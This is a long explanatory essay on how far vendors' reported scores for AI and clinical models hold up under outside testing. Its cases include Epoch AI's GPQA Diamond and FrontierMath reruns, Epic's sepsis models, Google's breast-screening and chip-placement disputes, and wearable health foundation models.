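A reader who traces a score to its source learns who measured it, but not whether someone else would get the same number. Outside scores have closely matched the vendors' on a simple multiple-choice test, but some have been far lower on a hard mathematics benchmark and in hospitals.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's published score on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question science test, with the score from Epoch's own runs.

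| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
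| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by its own standard error. The result must exceed 1.96 to be significant at the 5% level. It is 0.55 for GPT-5 and does not exceed 1.0 for any model. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from a third party that Mistral endorsed.

The result is good evidence against large exaggeration but not small. Depending on the model, a developer's score had to be 3.9 to 6.3 points off before the test would flag it. Majority voting could add that much to some models' scores, and Epoch found no sign of it. Publishing the highest-scoring of a few runs would probably add too little to be flagged.

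Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference is 1.1 points. This may be luck, since seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight. Developers and Epoch used the same questions, so comparing their results question by question would be more sensitive, but developers would have to release their models' answers to each one.

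GPQA Diamond also leaves an evaluator few choices, because the test consists of a prompt, a question and four possible answers. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not significant. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Close agreement on GPQA Diamond is therefore weak evidence for agent scores. The rerun of Terminal-Bench 2 by Gupta and colleagues is better evidence, and it mostly supported the published scores.

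### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with money from OpenAI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored over 25%, while every model then on the market scored below 2%. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch tested it and got about 10%, as Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports.

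The 15-point gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's is too large to be due to chance, since the standard errors are about 3.2 points for OpenAI's 180 problems and 1.8 points for Epoch's 290. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing per problem, or that the difference in problems may have contributed to the gap.

The change of problems was probably not the only cause. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If all 180 were still in the larger set, o3 would have scored at least 15.5% on it without solving any of the added problems. Epoch had moved ten problems to a public set, but even if o3 had solved all ten, the minimum would still be 12%.

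Statements from OpenAI staff and ARC Prize are direct evidence that the model and its compute budget had changed. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch's. ARC Prize, which had tested the early version, said the released o3 was a different model and that all its compute tiers were smaller. Wenda Zhou, who works at OpenAI, said the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use.

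Epoch's setup may also have contributed. In November 2025, Epoch raised its token limit tenfold, to 1,000,000, because models were reaching the limit more often. That implies a limit of about 100,000 when Epoch tested o3. If o3 often reached it, the 10% score understates what a customer could have got by paying for more tokens.

Nobody has separated these causes, and both scores may be correct. But the gap between them affects how o3 compares with its rivals. Fortune (2025) reports that the scores below 2% for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini came from Epoch. OpenAI's apparent lead of at least 23 points therefore came from comparing its own high-budget run with Epoch's ordinary runs of other models. With Epoch's score for o3, the lead is about 8 points.

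### Epic's sepsis model in 2021

In medicine, the best-known disagreement between vendor scores and outside measurements concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, offers a model that recalculates each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

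Epic and the University of Michigan researchers tested the model differently. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing records to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset by the doctor's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a more clinical definition and ignored scores that the model produced after a doctor had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition less useful to hospitals and patients. The drop in AUROC thus reflects both a new hospital and a stricter scoring rule.

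Epic disputed the study. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company's reply that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital needs to do first and chosen a low threshold. Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors might have missed.

The threshold can't explain the low AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients regardless of the threshold. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many sepsis cases. The point about tuning is stronger, since an untuned model may do worse than one adapted to the hospital. The 183 patients come from the study itself and make up 7% of the sepsis cases.

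### Newer tests of Epic's models

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, and its results in outside testing are much closer to the company's figures. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, where Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, which ran in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

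All four health systems had tuned the new model to their own patients, so the study can't show how well it works untuned. On Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, which had the highest share, the researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, it caught 42% of all sepsis cases. Excluding them is defensible, because a model can hardly give early warning of sepsis that is already present on arrival. But a hospital needs to know that they were excluded.

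The model also raised many false alarms despite its high AUROC. At the same threshold, 74% to 87% of the visits it flagged did not involve sepsis.

How a model is scored can affect its result more than who scores it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) scored the untuned second version in two ways on 31,951 hospital stays. The usual way gives each stay one score. For patients who developed sepsis, that score is the model's highest prediction in the eight hours before they developed it, and for everyone else it is the highest at any time. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. They then checked every hour whether recent predictions distinguished patients who would develop sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and false alerts per correct one rose from 6 to 24.

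Wong and colleagues got higher figures, 0.75 to 0.85, when they scored individual predictions with a 12-hour window. Their models were tuned and their method was somewhat different, so the 0.62 may not apply elsewhere. But a vendor and an outsider who both score whole stays could agree on 0.86 while the tool is much less accurate for the nurses using it.

Epic's other models show how much the gap can vary within one company. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined outside studies of five of them:

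| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Average outside AUROC | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models performed worse than Epic reported. The evidence for this is weaker for readmission than for sepsis. The lowest readmission result, 0.51, comes from a small study of patients receiving antibiotics outside hospital. Three Duke University hospitals got 0.72 to 0.76, about the same as Epic's figures or better.

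The end-of-life average also combines studies of very different patients. Two of the three studies covered only people with cancer and found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found 0.82. A model that easily separates healthy people from dying ones may be poor at ranking patients who are all seriously ill. Some of the gap between the average and Epic's 0.89 may therefore reflect who was in the studies.

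Performance also varies between hospitals, which an average doesn't show. In one study of the first sepsis model, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. A hospital choosing a model learns more from testing it on its own patients than from either column of the table.

### How outside measurements go wrong

Outside evaluators often depend on other companies' servers, where errors usually lower the score. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers while keeping everything else the same. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others capped answers at less than the advertised length. Providers had more trouble with the new GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, which is a problem for evaluators because they want to test new models as soon as possible.

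Testing a model through the wrong programming interface can lower its score as much as a faulty server can. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model's scores on the agent benchmark tau-bench differ by 23 percentage points between the company's own interface and the standard one that many evaluators use. An outside evaluator who chose the standard interface for convenience could seriously underestimate the model.

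Network errors and timeouts can lower a model's score, as Epoch's FrontierMath records show. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on the 48 hardest problems in July 2025, eight attempts ran into these errors, and Epoch generally counted them as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, or 2%. If it had also solved the eight problems affected by errors, it would have scored 19%. Epoch used a better method for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose provider also failed often. It drew a random sample of 100 problems and retried each one until it finished. The smaller sample made the score less precise, but server errors did not count against the model.

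The benchmark itself can be faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed another 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose, while their ranking stayed similar. OpenAI and Epoch had both tested o3 on the uncorrected version, so both scores were probably too low.

An evaluator can also change the test on purpose. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced version 4 of its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, with version 5. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to ninth about a week after its debut. About 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers, so Kimi may have benefited from public test material before. The physicist Stephen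 Hsu offers another explanation, that Chinese labs have not prioritised mathematics and science. The drop alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Evaluators who take vendors' money

Epoch AI's relationship with OpenAI is the best-documented conflict of interest. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and had access to the solutions, except for a planned set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was paying.

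According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI agreed only verbally not to train its models on the benchmark's problems. Outsiders can't check whether it kept the agreement. Even without training on the problems, a company that can read them knows more than its rivals about what the test rewards.

Despite the funding, Epoch published a score for o3 far below the one OpenAI reported. xAI also paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4, and Epoch published the 2% result. These cases are reassuring about Epoch's willingness to report bad news, but less so about subtler effects of funding, such as which models an evaluator tests first or how long it spends fixing errors that hurt a sponsor's model.

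Vendors can also benefit from an outside score without paying for it. Artificial Analysis, a private firm, tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon before its release and ranked it first. Google mentioned the ranking in the second sentence of its announcement. A company ranked ninth could have left that out, so the outside scores in launch posts are skewed towards good results even when each one is accurate.

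### Reading two scores together

When an outsider repeats a test and gets the vendor's score, a marking error or a hidden advantage such as extra attempts becomes much less likely. How much less likely depends on how independent the outsider's measurement was. Epoch says that evaluators of open models often have to experiment with their setup until they can replicate known scores. This is a sensible way to find faulty servers, but if an evaluator stops adjusting once the score matches the vendor's, the match is partly a result of the adjustments.

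Two measurements can also agree on a misleading number because they share a fault, such as broken problems, leaked questions or a scoring rule that inflates results.

An outside measurement can match a vendor's score for its own model without confirming that model's lead over a rival. Suppose a vendor reports 75% for its model A and 70% for a rival's model B, and an outside evaluator gets 74% for both. The evaluator has confirmed A's score to within a point but found no lead. Epoch's GPQA comparison covered only the scores developers reported for their own models, so it can't show whether they treated rival models fairly.

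Crashes, cut-off answers and unsuitable settings mostly lower scores, so an outside score below the vendor's may reflect the evaluator's mistakes. Such mistakes are less likely to explain an outside score for B well above the vendor's figure. If both tests used the same items, model version and number of attempts, the higher score strongly suggests that the vendor's test understated B's ability.

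A reader should check whether the model version, compute budget, test items and scoring rule match before blaming the vendor or the outside tester. The first three differed for o3, and the scoring rule differed for Epic's first sepsis model. If the scores still disagree once these match, that is good evidence that one of the measurements is wrong, and the answers to individual items are the best place to look for the reason.

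Even a reproducible score may be a poor guide to a model's usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

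## Results published without code, data or a usable model

Outsiders were able to test o3 and Epic's sepsis model because they could run the models themselves. Without a model to run, outsiders depend on whatever else the vendor has released.

### What each release lets an outsider do

Suppose a company reports that its model finds 80% of the cancers in a set of mammograms (breast X-rays). The test has six faults, and the table shows which release would most directly expose each one.

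| Release | What an outsider can do with it | Fault that stays hidden without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model through an interface | Try it on new mammograms | The model recognises a label that one hospital's scanner prints on suspicious images |
| The model's weights | Keep one fixed version and run it offline | The company retrained the model after the test, so customers get a different one |
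| Evaluation code | See how the company calculated the score | The code picks the alert threshold that works best on the test images themselves |
| Test items with diagnoses | Check the diagnoses and run other models on the same images | Some women recorded as having cancer had harmless lumps |
| Item-by-item outputs with diagnoses | Recalculate the score and compare models woman by woman | The company left out 25 women with cancer because the software couldn't process their images |
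| Training data | Look for overlap with the test | Some of the test images were also in the training data |

If the company scored 100 women with cancer and omitted another 25, counting those 25 as missed would lower the model's detection rate from 80% to 64%. Readers can find the omission from the model's outputs only if the file has a row for every woman, including those without a score.

An outsider who can get only one of these releases should usually ask for the model's output on each item, listed with the diagnosis. These outputs fit in a spreadsheet and reveal little about how the model works, but they can't show whether it will work at another hospital.

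The release also has to identify the exact version of everything. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist for scientific research that uses machine learning, asks for links to the specific dataset and code, a description of the computers used, instructions, and a script that reproduces every result in the paper.

### Google's breast-screening study

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, January 2020) reported that a Google system read mammograms better than individual radiologists. The study compared the system's readings with the decisions radiologists had originally made about 25,856 women in Britain and 3,097 in the United States.

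On the American data, the system found 9.4 percentage points more of the cancers and wrongly flagged 5.7 points fewer of the healthy women. In Britain, where two radiologists read each mammogram, it found 2.7 points more of the cancers than the first reader, a difference that could have been due to chance, and wrongly flagged 1.2 points fewer of the healthy women. It did not beat the two readers' joint decision. An outside research organisation also had six American radiologists read 500 mammograms, and the system's AUROC was 0.115 higher than their average.

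Google released neither the training code nor the trained model. The researchers said they could not feasibly release the code because it depended on Google's internal tools and hardware. Outsiders could apply for access to OPTIMAM, the database that held the British images, but the American images came from Northwestern Medicine under a licence that kept them private.

In October 2020, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues objected in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* that nobody could rebuild Google's system from its published description. The system combined three neural networks, and they looked for six basic training settings for each. Of the 16 settings that applied, eight were missing and one was unclear. Google's paper also didn't say how the company had randomly altered the training images, which can affect the result considerably.

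Haibe-Kains and colleagues suggested several ways around the obstacles. Google could publish the code even if outsiders couldn't run it, with a small artificial dataset to show how the code worked. If the images had to stay private, Google could release the model's predictions and the diagnoses, or let a few independent investigators check the analysis. They wrote that without such materials the paper was "a promotion of a closed technology".

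The Google researchers replied in the same issue of *Nature* and supplied the missing settings in an addendum. They said another group had already published results using OPTIMAM, which Google had helped to fund, and that they had no right to share the American images. They also said most of the important code was already public and the rest mainly moved data around Google's computers.

They had other reasons for keeping the model itself private. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, so releasing it without oversight could harm patients. An attacker might be able to extract information about patients in the training data from the model's weights. They also argued that developing medical technology has to remain commercially sustainable.

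Both sides had reasonable points, but much of the argument was about whether others could rebuild the system. Checking the reported margins is simpler. It requires the system's score for each woman, the radiologist's decision and the eventual diagnosis. The reply doesn't directly address the request for predictions and diagnoses, beyond a statement that Google was cautious about sharing anything derived from patient data.

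Access to the British images in OPTIMAM also helped less than the reply implies. The largest improvements were on the American images, and the test with six radiologists used only those. Without Google's model, other researchers could use the British images only to test their own systems.

Later evidence is more informative than the exchange. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested an updated version of the AI on mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. The AI found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the reader. These figures count cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after the mammogram, some of which may not have been visible at the time.

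This result makes the general claim made in 2020 more believable, but it can't confirm the original margins because the model had changed. The study also wasn't fully independent, since Google employees carried it out with hospitals and universities. The researchers replaced any woman whose images Google had already used to train or test the system, a safeguard that would have been hard for an outsider to copy because it requires knowing what was in the training data.

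Kelly and colleagues then ran the system on new mammograms at two screening services without letting it influence anyone's care. It flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the alert threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Only the first was within their target of two percentage points above the human rate.

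The researchers had set the original threshold using mammograms from around 2016, and both the scanners and the radiologists' habits had since changed. Releasing the old predictions could not have revealed this problem, because finding it required running the model on current images.

### Google's chip-placement method

The other dispute concerns a method for deciding where to put large components, such as blocks of memory, when designing a computer chip. In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system could do this in under six hours, and that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts on all the key measures.

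The system, now called AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning, meaning it improves by trial and error. It places the components one at a time, then receives a score called the *proxy cost*, a quick estimate based on wire length, density and congestion. A lower cost is better. One of Google's baselines was *simulated annealing*, a much older method that makes random changes to a layout and becomes less likely to accept changes that make it worse as it runs.

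Google released code in January 2022 but provided two important functions, including the one that calculates the proxy cost, only as binaries, which people can run but can't easily read. Most of the chip designs in the *Nature* paper were also confidential. That year, another group at Google wrote a paper reporting that well-built annealing beat the new method. Google declined to publish it after an internal committee decided that the paper's experiments did not support its conclusions.

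In 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published a reconstruction of the method, including their own versions of the two closed functions. They too found that annealing and human experts did better. They weren't entirely neutral, because Kahng had helped develop RePlAce, one of the methods Google said it had beaten.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the reconstruction had left out essential parts of the method, most importantly *pre-training*, in which the system practises on other chips first. They compared the test to judging a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. On one public design, a system without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained one produced in six.

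Cheng and colleagues replied that Google had not released scripts for pre-training at the time. Google's instructions also said that training from scratch gave results at least as good as those in the paper. Goldie and colleagues maintain that the code always supported pre-training, because pre-training only means running the method on several examples.

The San Diego researchers then repeated the work for *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. By then, Google had released a pre-trained model.

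| Condition | Google's 2021 paper | 2023 reconstruction | Updated study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 chip blocks | None | Google's released pre-trained model |
| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Chip technology | Below 7 nm, according to Google | 45 nm and 12 nm | 45 nm, 12 nm and 7 nm |

They also doubled the suggested length of training. They considered eight processors enough because Google researchers had recommended that setup in an earlier paper.

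The main comparison covered three designs, each in three chip technologies. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and Google's method, with or without pre-training, had the lowest in the other three. Annealing also used far less computation. On one design it took 896 processor-hours, compared with 21,507 for the pre-trained Google system, counting one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones.

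The new results show that Google was right to object to comparisons that left out pre-training. In the five cases on the two larger designs where both versions finished training, the pre-trained version's proxy cost was 8% to 15% lower than that of the version trained from scratch. In two of those cases, the pre-trained version beat annealing and the version trained from scratch did not.

The proxy cost is also a poor guide to the finished chip. Its rank correlation with the final measures of quality was between 0.05 and 0.40. Annealing gave shorter final wiring than the pre-trained system in seven of nine cases. Cheng and colleagues say the pre-trained system was ahead on one measure of timing in six of the nine, but their table shows annealing ahead in at least four.

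Annealing was tuned more than Google's method, an advantage that the table of conditions doesn't show. A fair test needs a strong baseline, and the researchers had improved annealing since 2023, lowering its proxy cost by up to 26%. But they ran Google's method close to its default settings, changing only one, on the recommendation of Google engineers.

### What a failed reconstruction can show

When another team rebuilds a method and can't reproduce the published result, the original claim may be wrong, the team may have made a mistake, or the method may need something its inventors never released. The last two explanations are much more likely when the released materials are incomplete.

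Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true. With complete materials, a careful team reproduces a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. If the team fails to reproduce the claim, the chance that it is true falls to 10%. If gaps in the materials mean that the team would reproduce a true claim only 40% of the time, a failure lowers that chance only to 40%. A success would still raise it to 80%.

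A vendor that withholds materials gains some protection from failed replications, intentionally or not, because it can always point to a difference between the reconstruction and the original. In this case the differences were real and one of them mattered, so Google's objection had some merit.

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to repeat a result that the inventors have published in full. Google had released the files for one 7 nm design, Ariane, along with its score, a proxy cost of 0.787. Cheng and colleagues got 0.772 when training from scratch and 0.761 with the pre-trained model. Both costs are slightly lower, and therefore better, than Google's, so they were probably running the method correctly. Annealing did better than both, with a cost of 0.750.

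That makes the updated study much stronger evidence than the 2023 one, at least for public designs, but it still can't show what happened on Google's confidential chips. Training also sometimes worked and sometimes failed with the same settings, design and computer, so even an exact copy of the original experiment could fail.

Google's evidence for those chips comes mostly from inside the company. A second Google team reproduced the *Nature* results before the code release, and Google used 10, 15 and then 25 of the system's layouts in three successive generations of its AI chips. Google's engineers evidently found the layouts good enough to manufacture, but that doesn't show how well annealing would have done on the same chips if applied with the same care.

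*Nature* investigated the complaints and published an addendum in September 2024 that left the paper's results unchanged. Cheng and colleagues say that no outside team had published a successful reproduction as of November 2025.

Google also had trouble checking its critics' work. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the processed design files behind the 2023 results and never got them. The San Diego group has published the data and scripts for the updated study, and several outsiders, including one of the journal's reviewers, have reproduced its annealing results.

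### Good reasons to withhold, and partial substitutes

Privacy is a strong reason to withhold medical images and the private datasets behind many wearable health models, but a much weaker reason to withhold code. A hospital or trusted laboratory can also test a model for outsiders and publish the score without showing them the patients' data. In Kelly and colleagues' live test, software at the hospitals removed patients' identities before sending images to Google's system. When the data stay private, the public has to trust whoever runs the test, so it matters who pays them.

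Benchmark makers keep test questions private to keep them out of training data. Instead of publishing the full set, the benchmark's owner usually tests every model and publishes a few sample questions. The owner can also publish a digital fingerprint of the full set beforehand and release the questions when it retires them, which would prove that it hadn't changed them. But mistakes like those in FrontierMath can last longer when few people can see the questions.

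A vendor may have good security reasons to withhold a model, as with the version of GPT-6 Astra that writes working attacks on software. A government institute or another approved tester can run the unrestricted model and report the score without publishing the attacks. The vendor should also publish the score of the version that customers can use. This takes little extra work, and anyone with an account can check the score if the test questions are available.

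Commercial secrecy is the hardest reason to judge from outside, because the company decides what counts as a secret. An interface lets people test a model without seeing how it works. But Kapoor and colleagues warn that companies can change such models without adequate notice, so outsiders need a dated version that stays the same. If the company also releases the model's outputs and a scoring script, outsiders can still check the original result after the company retires the model.

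Sometimes another company's licence terms prevent a vendor from publishing details. In a blind test in 2020, Google's engineers compared AlphaChip with two leading commercial tools on 20 chip blocks. AlphaChip beat one by 13 to 4 with three ties and the other by 15 to 1 with four ties. Google says the tools' licences prohibit public comparisons, so outsiders cannot tell which products lost or how they were set up. Two of the largest suppliers, Cadence and Synopsys, have relaxed their rules since 2022, which allowed Cheng and colleagues to publish the scripts they ran in Cadence's software.

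### Results that anyone can check from the output

Some results can be checked from the output alone, without any of these arrangements. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a post on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false, as Monash Lens reports in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. He had found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5.

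The conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so it never sends two different points to the same place.

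The mathematician Terence Tao wrote out the counterexample on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. For the second point, xy is −3/2. The first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second gives −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. It remains to show that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which algebra software can do routinely.

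Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The determinant could have had 1,329 other terms, but all of them cancel out. (Tao gives 1,299 in his post, but his formula yields 1,329.) Tao thought a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find such an example.

Other people confirmed the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture almost at once. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks it with the proof software Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. *Jacobian conjecture solution*, on the blog Quantum Calculus, gives Mathematica code that verifies it. Nobody needed access to Fable 5 to check the result, so it made no difference that the discovery came from a company that sells the model.

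The formula proves that the conjecture is false, but it doesn't show how many attempts Fable 5 made, what they cost or how much Alpöge guided it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, points out that the AI didn't explain its answer either, and mathematicians had to work out afterwards why the example exists.

Readers can't verify a benchmark score from the answers alone, even if they can check every answer. If a vendor publishes 90 correct proofs and says that its model solved 90 of 100 problems, anyone can check the proofs, but not whether the model had one attempt at each problem or a thousand.

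A chip layout is easier to check than a mammogram reading but harder than a formula. Anyone with the design files and suitable software can measure a layout's wire length and timing without knowing how it was made. Google could therefore settle part of its dispute by publishing AlphaChip's best layouts for the public designs. Outsiders could then compare them with the annealing layouts that Cheng and colleagues have already released. Google would also need to state the computing time and any manual adjustments, because the layout files don't show them.

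## A worked reading of wearable health models

Google and other companies want to use smartwatch recordings to predict whether the wearer has high blood pressure, depression or early diabetes. They have plenty of recordings but few diagnoses, so they train their models in two stages. In *pre-training*, a large model learns patterns from recordings without health labels, often by reconstructing parts that researchers hid. The model then turns each person's recordings into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and a much simpler model learns to predict a diagnosis from those numbers. A model that developers pre-train once and reuse for many tasks is called a *foundation model*.

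The older approach needs no pre-training. Researchers calculate *engineered features*, such as average heart rate and the regularity of daily activity, and give them to an ordinary statistical model. A foundation model for wearables is worth its cost only if it clearly beats this approach.

### Why watches leave gaps

*LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google dataset of 40 million hours of data from 60,440 people, with 26 measurements per minute from five sensors. None of its 1.6 million days is complete. On average, 49% of a day's measurements are missing, even after the researchers discarded days with more than 80% missing.

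Every signal stops when the watch is charging or off the wrist. The watch also turns off individual sensors in some modes, and software deletes impossible values, such as a heart rate of zero. The gaps are therefore often long, affect several signals at once and depend on what the wearer is doing. If someone takes the watch off at night, the data is missing for the hours that mattered most in Google's test of predicting high blood pressure.

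### LSM-2's two kinds of gap

Google's earlier model, LSM-1, needed complete data, so the researchers filled each gap with a straight line between the nearest known values. LSM-2 leaves the gaps in. Its pre-training works like this:

1. The software cuts each signal into ten-minute pieces, or 3,744 pieces per day.
2. It marks the pieces that are really missing.
3. It hides more pieces in one of three ways, chosen at random: 80% of all pieces, half of the time slots across every signal, or half of the signals for the whole day.
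4. The model sees what is left and reconstructs the day.
5. The software scores only the pieces it hid on purpose, because it knows their true values.

The same placeholder marks both kinds of gap. In use, the model skips real gaps and bases the embedding only on recorded pieces.

LSM-2 is barely better than LSM-1 on ordinary test data. Its AUROC for high blood pressure is 0.754, against 0.739 for LSM-1, and its AUROC for anxiety is 0.758, against 0.743. LSM-1 is very slightly ahead at recognising activities and estimating age. The blood pressure and anxiety tests use 90,186 days of data, but these apparently come from only 729 people. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, so the leads may be due to chance.

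The larger differences appeared when the researchers removed a sensor or part of the day from the test data. They measured these with F1, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Both models scored about 0.47 at recognising activities before any data was removed. Without the motion sensor, LSM-2 fell to 0.20 and LSM-1 to 0.14. With part of the day missing, LSM-2 averaged 0.43 and LSM-1 averaged 0.26. LSM-2 did better in 11 of the 12 removal tests.

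### Did LSM-1 get equal treatment?

The comparison was fair in some ways, since Google trained both models from scratch on the same recordings for the same number of steps. But it trained LSM-1 only with randomly scattered pieces missing, whereas LSM-2 also trained with whole signals and whole time slots missing, which is close to what the removal tests measure. Filling gaps with straight lines also can't work when an entire sensor is missing, because there are no known values to draw a line between. The paper doesn't say what LSM-1 received instead.

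The tests therefore can't separate the benefit of leaving real gaps in from the benefit of better practice. A fairer baseline would use filled-in data but hide pieces in all three ways. Xu and colleagues trained a version of LSM-2 without marking the real gaps, and it scored somewhat lower on ordinary data (0.445 against 0.474 for activities). But they left it out of the removal tests, where it would have been most useful.

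Some evidence suggests that the practice matters. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other gap-filling models improved substantially when they trained on randomly hidden ten-minute pieces.

A model trained on filled-in data can also score well. ResNet, a standard neural network trained on such data specifically to recognise activities, reached an F1 of 0.729, far above LSM-2's 0.474. LSM-2 was at a disadvantage because the researchers trained only a simple linear model on top of it. But they left ResNet out of the removal tests too.

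LSM-2 also beat three other pre-training methods, but this is weak evidence in its favor. Those methods had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.57 for high blood pressure, barely better than guessing, and the researchers suspect that they had not set them up well enough.

### SensorFM's 34 wins out of 35

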